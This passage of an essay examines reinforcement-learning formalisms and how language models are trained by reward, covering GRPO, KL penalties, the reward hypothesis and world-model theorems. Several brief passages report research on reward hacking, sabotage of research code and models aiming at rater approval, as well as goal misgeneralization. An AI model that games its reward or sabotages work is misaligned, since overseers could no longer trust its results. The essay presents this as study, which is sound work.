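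- Situations arise that did not occur in training.

The history process that Behdin and colleagues borrow has a fixed reward function, so changing goals don't fit into it easily. The designer would have to include the current priorities in the agent's observations, much as a car's state could include the current importance of fuel.

One example is Cursor Tab, which suggests code to programmers and handles more than 400 million requests a day. Its developers release a new model, collect data on which suggestions users accept, and update the model within about two hours. They reported 21% fewer suggestions and a 28% higher acceptance rate. Another example is the ride service Lyft. In 2021 it introduced an algorithm that matched drivers with passengers and learned from the results as they came in. Each match moves a driver and so changes which matches are possible next. Lyft attributed more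 than $30 million in extra annual revenue to the algorithm.

These results are impressive, but they don't isolate the benefit of endless learning. Some of Cursor's gain may come simply from training on users' choices, which developers could do once and then stop. A model that its developers replace every two hours still has a fixed policy between replacements, so it differs from a periodically retrained model partly in how often it changes.

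An agent that continues to learn is also harder to check. Lyft's engineers wrote that "trusting an algorithm that can update itself is difficult", and they ran extensive experiments before using theirs worldwide. If a recommendation system can earn more reward by changing its users' tastes, continued learning gives it more time to discover how. Behdin and colleagues argue convincingly that fixed policies waste information, but the information's value depends on whether the reward still measures what the designers want.

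### A world that doesn't wait

An agent can also be too slow for its world. In an MDP, the state stays fixed while the agent thinks. In *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Zhao (2025) calls this the implicit assumption of a pause-able environment. The assumption suits untimed chess but not driving.

If the delay is always one step, enlarging the state repairs the model. In *Real-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Ramstedt and Pal (2019) describe an agent that selects its next action while the previous one takes effect. They prove that this is equivalent to an ordinary MDP whose state is a pair (s, a), where s is the original state and a is the pending action. With 10 states and 4 actions, the new MDP has 40 states. A fixed delay of five steps would need a list of five pending actions, or 10 × 4⁵ = 10,240 states.

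Even the one-step delay makes learning harder, because an action no longer affects the next reward. Ramstedt and Pal found that a leading algorithm did worse in the real-time versions of several simulated tasks. They designed another algorithm to use the known structure of the delay, and it outperformed the first.

A further problem arises when agents can think for longer about harder decisions, because they then choose how long to delay. *Enabling Realtime Reinforcement Learning at Scale with Staggered Asynchronous Inference* (2024) points out that the designer must specify what happens when no action is ready, and recommends a preset default. In *Finding the Time to Think*, Muppidi, Darwish and colleagues (2026) instead have a fast policy supply an action for each frame while the agent searches for a good move. In their versions of Pac-Man, Tetris and Snake, the agent can search for one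 to four frames, and the search takes the fast policy's actions into account when it predicts the state in which its own move will take effect.

Adding pending actions to the state becomes awkward here, because the state would also have to record which search is running and how far it has got. Muppidi and colleagues instead treat each search and the quick actions that accompany it as one long action. The Bellman equation still applies, except that when a long action lasts k frames, the value of the state that follows is discounted by γᵏ.

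The agent must also decide how long to search. That decision takes time too, so the agent could first decide how long to spend on it, and so on in a regress. The statistician I. J. Good discussed this kind of rationality in 1952, and in 1991 Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald defined the value of a computation as the improvement it brings to a decision minus the loss from the time it takes. Muppidi and colleagues stop the regress by training a small network to choose the search time, because the network's running time is negligible compared with a search. Across five games, including timed versions of Hex and Go, their agent did better than agents that always searched for a fixed time.

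An agent trained as if thinking took no time can learn very bad habits. In *Engagement Process*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2026) gave agents tasks with deadlines and five ways of thinking, with the slower ones being more accurate. They trained one agent in a world that paused while it thought and another in a world that kept running, then tested both with time passing as they thought.

| Trained in a world that | Chose the slowest way of thinking | Missed the deadline | Succeeded |
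|---|---|---|---|
| waits | 93.6% | 79.0% | 16.1% |
| doesn't wait | 21.2% | 0% | 46.7% |

Language models have similar difficulties. Wen, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments*, tested them in three games that advanced each time the model produced a set number of tokens (short pieces of text). As the time pressure rose, the average score of an agent that planned at length fell from 0.92 to 0.05, because it acted on plans for situations that had passed. Time pressure didn't affect an agent that always answered quickly, but its score fell from 0.89 to 0.15 as the games became harder. A combination of the two, in which the quick model could read the slow model's unfinished reasoning, still scored 0.58 under the greatest time pressure and 0.50 in the hardest games.

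Li and colleagues propose a formalism in which actions and observations are separate events on a shared timeline, so an observation can arrive while the agent is still thinking or acting. They concede that it can't express more than a POMDP with a large enough state. But it makes delays and interruptions explicit, so a designer is less likely to leave them out. This seems a reasonable benefit, and their experiment shows what can happen when a designer omits them.

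Memory can also be costly. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (Benthall and Lujan, 2026) describes a consumer who sees only a total amount of money and so can't tell a lasting rise in income from a temporary one. Remembering past totals would help, but memories drift at random, and the consumer has to pay to keep them accurate. In this model, halving the typical size of the drift doubles the cost.

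Benthall and Lujan say that a POMDP can't represent this problem, because the usual way of solving one assumes that the agent remembers everything relevant in its observations. A designer could treat the memory as part of the environment and make maintaining it an action with a negative reward. The policy would then have to depend only on what the agent currently observes, including its imperfect memory. But the designer would have to add that restriction, since a POMDP ordinarily lets an agent use its whole history without penalty.

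## Language models trained by reward

Language models are the most general AI systems now in use. They choose each token based on the prompt and everything they have written since, so they have an exact record of their recent past. Developers first train them to predict text, then use reinforcement learning to improve their answers during post-training. Researchers have described the models' training as a decision process in several ways.

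### Three ways to set up the problem

In the most common formulation, each token is an action. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) defines the state as the prompt plus the tokens written so far. The next state is that text with the chosen token added to the end. The reward is 0 until the model chooses the token that ends its answer. The model then receives a score for the whole answer, such as 1 for a correct solution and 0 for a wrong one. Rewards are not discounted. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) considers discounting less important here than usual because the score applies to the whole answer.

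*CPGD* (2025) also presents a second formulation, in which the whole answer is one action. The prompt is the only state, and the episode ends after one step. *A Survey of Frontiers in LLM Reasoning* (2025) describes a compromise in which each step of the model's reasoning is an action.

Suppose a model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and writes answers of 1,000 tokens. There are then 100,000^1,000, or 10^5000, possible answers. In the first formulation, the model makes 1,000 choices, each among 100,000 actions, and can end in any of 10^5000 states. The second formulation does not reduce this number, because the model instead makes one choice among 10^5000 actions.

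The third formulation is for agents that use tools. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) contrasts the one-step problem with a POMDP in which the agent acts many times and the world changes between actions. In an example from *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026), a model shops on a website. The model sees its instructions and the current page, then writes a command to search or click a button, and the site returns another page. The hidden state includes everything the site doesn't display.

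| | Each token is an action | The answer is an action | Agent with tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| State | prompt and text so far | prompt | partly hidden, such as a website |
| Choices at each step | 100,000 | 10^5000 | any text, including commands |
| Number of steps | 1,000 | 1 | one per turn |
| Between actions | nothing happens | nothing happens | the environment responds |

The first two formulations give every policy the same expected reward, because the probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. But only the first gives a value to an unfinished answer. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, this value is the probability that the model will finish correctly. Suppose it is 0.4 at the start, 0.7 after one opening sentence and 0.1 after a different one. A learning algorithm with access to these values could favor the first opening before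 the answer is complete.

GRPO, which DeepSeek used to train its reasoning model R1, ignores this information. It samples a group of answers to the same prompt, subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score and divides by the standard deviation. If two of eight answers are correct, each correct answer gets about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.58. Every token in an answer gets the same number, so training also discourages the good steps in a wrong answer. If all eight answers are wrong, their scores are the same and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

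Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025), in *RL in Name Only?*, conclude that this training is really a contextual bandit, a one-step choice in which the best option depends on the context. They prove that under some simplifying assumptions GRPO is equivalent to sampling answers, checking them, and using them for ordinary supervised training, with wrong answers counting negatively. On two reasoning benchmarks this simpler procedure did about as well as GRPO. They also attribute the growing length of models' answers to the way GRPO divides an answer's score by its number of tokens, which gives a wrong answer of 1,000 tokens a tenth of the penalty per token that a wrong answer of 100 tokens gets.

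The critics are right about how GRPO assigns credit, but a reward that arrives only at the end doesn't turn a problem into a bandit. AlphaZero, a program that taught itself Go, chess and shogi, also received no reward until the game ended. In Go, however, an opponent moves between the program's actions, and nothing comparable happens between a model's tokens. The criticism is much weaker for agents that use tools, because the tools return results between the agent's actions.

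### The price of using the whole text as the state

The token formulation has the Markov property because its state is the full history, but this means a model hardly ever sees the same long state twice. Processing the full history also takes a lot of computation. *The Markovian Thinker* (2025) points out that for standard models the total computation grows with the square of the length, so ten times as much reasoning takes about a hundred times as much computation. It proposes that the model read a state of constant size instead. *Emergent Slow Thinking in LLMs as Inverse Tree Freezing* (2025) notes that the number of states a model needs depends on how many different futures it must distinguish, which may be far smaller than the number of texts.

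Yuan and Xie (2026), in *Breaking the Capability Ceiling of LLM Post-Training by Reintroducing Markov States*, measured how much relying on the full history hinders learning. Their first test was a combination lock with ten positions and two actions. The right action moves the agent forward one position, and the wrong one sends it back to the start. A small network that saw its position learned the combination within 30,000 steps, while one that saw only its past actions had not opened the lock after 800,000. The first network had only ten possible inputs, while the second had more than a thousand from sequences of up to nine actions alone.

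They then trained a language model with four billion parameters on three kinds of puzzle. The table gives the percentage of attempts that succeeded.

| What the model saw before each move | Sudoku | Sokoban | Futoshiki |
|---|---|---|---|
| the first board and its own moves | 93.5 | 2.3 | 0.1 |
| every board and move so far | 91.1 | 57.4 | 44.4 |
| the current board only | 97.1 | 76.1 | 75.0 |

The second version did worse than the third even though it had all the same information, so the extra history hurt its performance. However, Yuan and Xie did not let the models reason in writing before a move, because the models would then have worked out the later boards. A model that writes "the board now looks like this" adds a compact state to its own history. Puzzles also have an obvious compact state, but nobody knows what the equivalent would be for a half-written legal argument.

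### The case that reward is enough

These formulations describe what a model is trained on, but they don't explain why training on reward should lead to intelligence. Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Reward is enough*, offer an explanation:

1. An agent receives a reward in an environment as rich as the natural world.
2. In such an environment, an agent can't collect much reward without many different abilities.
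3. Behaviour that maximises reward must therefore exhibit those abilities.
4. So a single goal can account for all of them, and no ability needs a goal of its own.

"Reward is enough" first gives the example of a squirrel that tries to minimise hunger. The squirrel needs perception to identify good nuts, knowledge of nuts, motor control to collect them, planning to decide where to hide them, memory to find them again, and enough social intelligence to bluff about where they are hidden. The second example is a kitchen robot whose only reward is for cleanliness. It needs most of the same abilities, plus language to predict a mess from what people say, and it has to persuade young children to make less mess.

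They go through the main abilities in turn:

- Knowledge and learning. A newborn gazelle must know at once how to flee a lion. But a human may be born in the Arctic or in Africa, and no brain could hold in advance what every possible life requires, so people have to learn.
- Perception. The cost of mistaking a crocodile for a log depends on whether the animal is swimming. A reward reflects this, but a fixed penalty for wrong labels does not.
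- Social intelligence. Other agents are part of the environment, and an agent that can anticipate them earns more.
- Language. Understanding a warning prevents harm, and negotiation can bring food.
- Generalisation. An animal that eats fruit may meet a new tree every day.
- Imitation. A baby gains from watching its mother, and someone who sees a log across a stream may get the idea of a bridge.
- General intelligence. A long and varied life contains so many smaller goals that pursuing one reward takes a flexible ability to achieve them all.

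Silver and colleagues suggest that almost any reward might be enough to produce general intelligence. An agent that earns 1 for each round pebble it collects may end up studying tides, inventing machines or founding a pebble company. They say that one can trivially encode any behaviour by rewarding it directly, but their claim is stronger: abilities arise without anyone rewarding them directly. They separately conjecture that an agent could acquire these abilities in practice by trial and error. Their best evidence is AlphaZero, which was rewarded only for winning and developed new openings and a good sense of when to play safe. They give no guarantee about how much experience such learning would take.

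TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) calls the hypothesis "so vague as to be almost meaningless" and objects that its supporters mostly repeat that known abilities are consistent with it. Glukhov (2022), in *Reward is not enough*, argues that reward maximisation fails to explain knowledge, learning or language, and traces the idea to behaviourism and to the economist's picture of people as maximisers of gain. Silver and colleagues reply to the comparison with behaviourism that their agents can build and use internal states. (The critics who want vector rewards accept much of the argument and object to the single number.)

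The charge of vagueness is fair for the third step, which is true almost by definition if the second is accepted. The conjecture about learning, however, could be false. A pebble collector that starts with no knowledge will be rewarded for picking up nearby pebbles, and it won't learn from those rewards to form a company. The gazelle raises the same difficulty, since Silver and colleagues concede that an animal can't learn from experience what it needs to know before it has any experience. Evolution gave the gazelle that knowledge, and a designer has to give it to a machine in some other way.

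### Learning from experience

Four years later, Silver and Sutton applied similar ideas to language models in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They argue that imitating people can't take a system far beyond what people know, and that the supply of useful human data is running out. The agents they propose would learn from streams of experience that last for years, including after release. These agents would act through computers and laboratory equipment as well as conversation, and would plan by predicting the effects of their actions instead of copying human reasoning.

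Silver and Sutton's most important proposal is that reward should measure the consequences of an agent's actions, which they call grounded reward. If an expert scores a cake recipe by reading it, before anyone has baked the cake, the agent can never discover a good recipe that the expert underrates. A grounded reward would come from someone who eats the cake. Other examples are exam results for a tutor and measured carbon dioxide for an agent that works on global warming. AlphaProof, a program that proves theorems, began with about 100,000 formal proofs by people and generated a hundred million more, which a proof checker judged.

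Silver and Sutton concede that one fixed signal doesn't seem suitable for an assistant that has to do whatever its user wants. They suggest that a neural network compute the reward from signals such as heart rate, sleep and steps when the user asks to get fitter, and from exam results when the user asks to learn Spanish. Feedback on the user's satisfaction would then correct the network over time. The reward is still a scalar, but much of the problem is now how the network should compute it, including what counts as "fitter" and how to weigh sleep against steps. The proposal also brings back human judgement, though people now judge an action after experiencing its consequences instead of before.

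### Prediction first, reward second

Language models got most of their abilities from pretraining, not in the way the 2021 argument describes. During pretraining, a model predicts the next token of existing text, and training raises the probability it gives to the token that actually follows. Even if we call the logarithm of that probability a reward, the model's prediction has no effect on what text comes next, so the model has nothing to explore and never has to accept a lower reward now for a higher one later.

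Silver and colleagues knew that prediction had brought great progress in language, and claimed only that it might not produce the full richness of language, including its use to influence others. A defender of their hypothesis could add that people wrote the training text in pursuit of their own rewards. That may explain why language abilities exist, but not how a model acquired them, and it makes the hypothesis harder to test.

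Pretraining also affects what reward can do afterwards. Developers commonly choose a policy π to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

where r(x, y) is the reward for answer y to prompt x, and π₀ is the model before this stage. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new probabilities are from the old ones, and β is the price of changing them. For any prompt, the best policy multiplies the old probability of each answer by e^(r/β) and then rescales the results to add up to 1. With β = 0.2, a correct answer with a reward of 1 has its weight multiplied by about 148. If the old model was right 1% of the time, the best policy is right 60% of the time. If it was right once in a million attempts, the best policy is right about once in 7,000, and if it was never right, it still never is.

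The penalty also takes this objective outside ordinary reward maximisation. It depends on the probabilities of all possible answers, not just on the one the model writes, so the best policy randomises, and a mixture of two equally good policies can be better than either. This breaks the independence axiom, as the factory's limit on average emissions did. (Samineni and colleagues leave the penalty out, citing findings that it has little effect on performance.)

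In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) tested how much the starting probability matters. They rewarded models only for producing one exact film quotation.

| Model | Produced the quotation before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 3.52% | 99.9% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.48% | 10.0% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.31% | 0.71% |
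| Qwen3-8B | 0.00% | 0.00% |

The largest model learned nothing, because it never produced the quotation and so never received the reward. Rewarding answers for being close to the quotation instead raised the success rate of Qwen3-1.7B to nearly 50%. On one problem from a mathematics competition, another model's success rate rose from 3.9% to 10.2% with a reward for the right answer alone, and to 92.2% with partial credit for intermediate steps.

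Clay and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning can teach behaviour that the original model almost never produces. They make a good case that weak results often come from rewards that are too rare. But both models that improved this way had occasionally succeeded beforehand. A version of the mathematics model first trained away from the answer learned some of the steps with partial credit, but still scored 0%. The partial credit also rewarded five known parts of the solution, so whoever wrote the reward had already solved the problem. A grounded reward for an unsolved problem wouldn't provide that help.

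### When reward produces thinking

Reasoning models write long passages of working before they answer. These passages earn no reward and change nothing outside the model, so it isn't obvious why training by reward should encourage them. *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?* (Hanna and Corrado, 2025) studies this question using a thought MDP, which is an ordinary MDP with an added thought state that the agent can change through thought actions. A thought action takes one step, earns no reward and leaves the outside world unchanged.

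The first result is that an optimal policy never thinks. If a policy thinks for k steps before acting, discounting multiplies the value of what follows by γᵏ, so it would do better to take the same action immediately. The proof assumes that rewards are never negative, since otherwise an agent might think just to delay a penalty.

Thinking can still help an agent whose policy isn't optimal yet. Suppose that acting now is worth 0.5, and that one thought would put the agent in a state where its existing policy earns 0.6. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the thought is worth 0.54, so a policy improvement step selects it. If the policy earned only 0.55 in the new state, the thought would be worth 0.495 and the agent would act at once. In one illustration, an agent has two thought states, and its initial policy walks away from a goal in one and towards it in the other. After one round of improvement,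 the agent changes its thought state first and then walks to the goal. After ten rounds, it has learned to walk there directly and no longer thinks.

Reward alone can therefore produce thinking if the agent starts with useful behaviour that a thought can call up. Hanna and Corrado tested whether language models meet this condition by asking them to add five four-digit numbers. When the prompt included correct running totals that left only one addition to do, one model's accuracy rose from 5% to 96% and another's from 0% to 49%. This shows that good working helps, but not that the models would have written it themselves.

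In a second experiment, a small network learned to imitate an agent that announces "A" before walking to one corner of a grid and "B" before walking to the opposite one. The network then received a reward only for visiting both corners in order. It learned to output "A", walk to the first corner, output "B" and walk to the second. It learned much faster than a copy that could not output the letters, and networks without the earlier training learned nothing.

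The claim that optimal policies never think is less relevant to real language models. Token generation is usually modeled without a discount, so thinking doesn't lower the return and a policy that thinks can also be optimal. An MDP also lets a policy be any function, with no limit on the computation it needs. A real network may be unable to add five numbers in one pass, however well it is trained, and then its best option is still to write down the steps. Hanna and Corrado mention limited capacity as a subject for later work.

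### Objective, training signal and goal

The word "reward" can refer to the mathematical quantity that defines which policy is best, the number that determines how a training algorithm changes the network, or possibly a goal of the finished system. An agent like AIXI combines all three because it chooses its actions by predicting reward. This is why Ring and Orseau's reward-seeking agent uses the delusion box. A language model trained with GRPO usually doesn't receive its score as input, and the score only scales the change to its parameters.

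In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Alex Turner argued that people wrongly shift from the second meaning to the third. Suppose a trainer presses a button whenever an agent puts rubbish in a bin. The press strengthens whatever computation led to the action. That computation may involve only rubbish and bins, not the button, so the agent needn't come to want button presses.

Clay and colleagues show reward acting only as a training signal. They trained models with random scores, which contain no information about what anyone wants. A model already strong in mathematics improved on mathematics tests after training on 100 mathematics prompts. Another model's score on a set of school problems fell from 86% to about 32%. In both cases, the random scores mainly strengthened answers the model was already likely to give.

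There are two good replies to Turner. The first is that some systems do search for actions with high predicted reward, as AlphaZero does when it looks for winning moves. Ajeya Cotra made the second in 2022, arguing that a capable model that understands its training may do best by aiming at high ratings. If raters misjudge 5% of answers, a model that aims at the ratings earns more reward on those answers than an honest model, so training favours it, provided it has already started to reason about ratings.

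Experiments suggest that what a model learns from reward depends on details that the reward function leaves out. Langosco and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on a video game in which a coin was always at the far right of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the right-hand end, so it had not learned to seek the coin, let alone the reward. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, found that a language model that learned to cheat on programming tasks also began to misbehave elsewhere, for instance by sabotaging research code. When they told the model in its training prompts that cheating was acceptable, it still cheated, but most of the other misbehaviour disappeared.

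Turner is right that training a system on a reward doesn't automatically make the system want it, though some systems might. This matters for the formalism because a reward function can represent a designer's preferences perfectly, as the Markov Reward Theorem allows, without determining what the trained system will pursue.

### What a competent agent must know

The formalism can still support conclusions about what is inside an agent. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove that any agent that reliably achieves a wide range of multi-step goals must contain a model of its environment. They use a controlled Markov process without rewards, in which the agent receives goals such as "reach this state, then take that action", and either/or combinations of them. The theorem requires the agent's success rate to be at least 1 − δ times the best possible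 rate for every goal with up to n steps.

The proof extracts the model by asking the agent to choose. Suppose a switch works with an unknown probability P each time the agent presses it. Offer the agent a goal with two options: signal red and have the switch work at most k times in 100 presses, or signal green and have it work more than k times. A competent agent signals green when k is low and red when k is high. The value of k at which it changes its answer is close to 100P, so its choices reveal the probability. The error in each estimated probability is at most

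√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, this is about 0.07 if the agent can handle goals with 101 steps, and about 0.007 for goals with 10,001 steps. So even an agent that often fails must know its environment well if it can pursue very long goals. The theorem doesn't apply to agents that care only about the immediate result of each action. Richens and colleagues prove that one can't infer any of the probabilities from such an agent's behaviour, even if the agent is optimal.

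In an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, the trained agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's condition. A version of the method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, and the error fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

The theorem gives partial support to the idea that competence brings other abilities with it. But it applies only to agents that are competent at many goals set by someone else, which is more than maximising one reward. It also assumes a finite environment with fixed rules, where the agent sees the whole state and can get from any state to any other. A language model that shops online meets none of these conditions exactly. The theorem also shows only that the policy contains the information, not that the agent uses it to plan.

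### Goals that are hard to score

A program can check a proof or run code, but it can't check whether an essay is wise. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. Training by reward plausibly explains part of this gap, because a model can attempt a verifiable task millions of times and get a reliable score each time.

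For open-ended tasks, Silver and colleagues suggest human feedback, which can express a goal of the form "I'll know it when I see it". This feedback produces a number, but the number measures what a judge thought of an answer, so a persuasive wrong answer may score higher than a correct but dull one.

Developers also state goals in prose. Since October 2026, OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, has been organised around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Within firm limits, it treats a user's instructions as usually the clearest sign of what the user values. OpenAI says it relies on values because more capable models need judgement in situations their instructions don't cover.

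The formalism allows a goal to be written as text. In *Expanding LLM Agent Boundaries with Strategy-Guided Exploration* (2026), the agent receives a written description of its goal, while a separate model computes the reward. A judge could likewise read the Model Spec and score each answer against it. If one answer respects a user's privacy and another warns someone of danger, the judge might give them 0.7 and 0.8. The second answer then ranks higher, even though the Model Spec may not specify which concern takes priority. The reward therefore represents the judge's interpretation of the goal and is more definite than the goal itself.

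Abel and Ho ask how long it takes to write down a goal. Prose has an advantage here because its reader already knows what honesty and harm are, so a few pages can guide choices among 10^5000 possible answers. A reward function needs that knowledge too, and in practice it comes from a person or another language model. The result is still a scalar, as a defender of the reward hypothesis can point out, but most of what specifies the goal is then in the text and in the judge's understanding of it.
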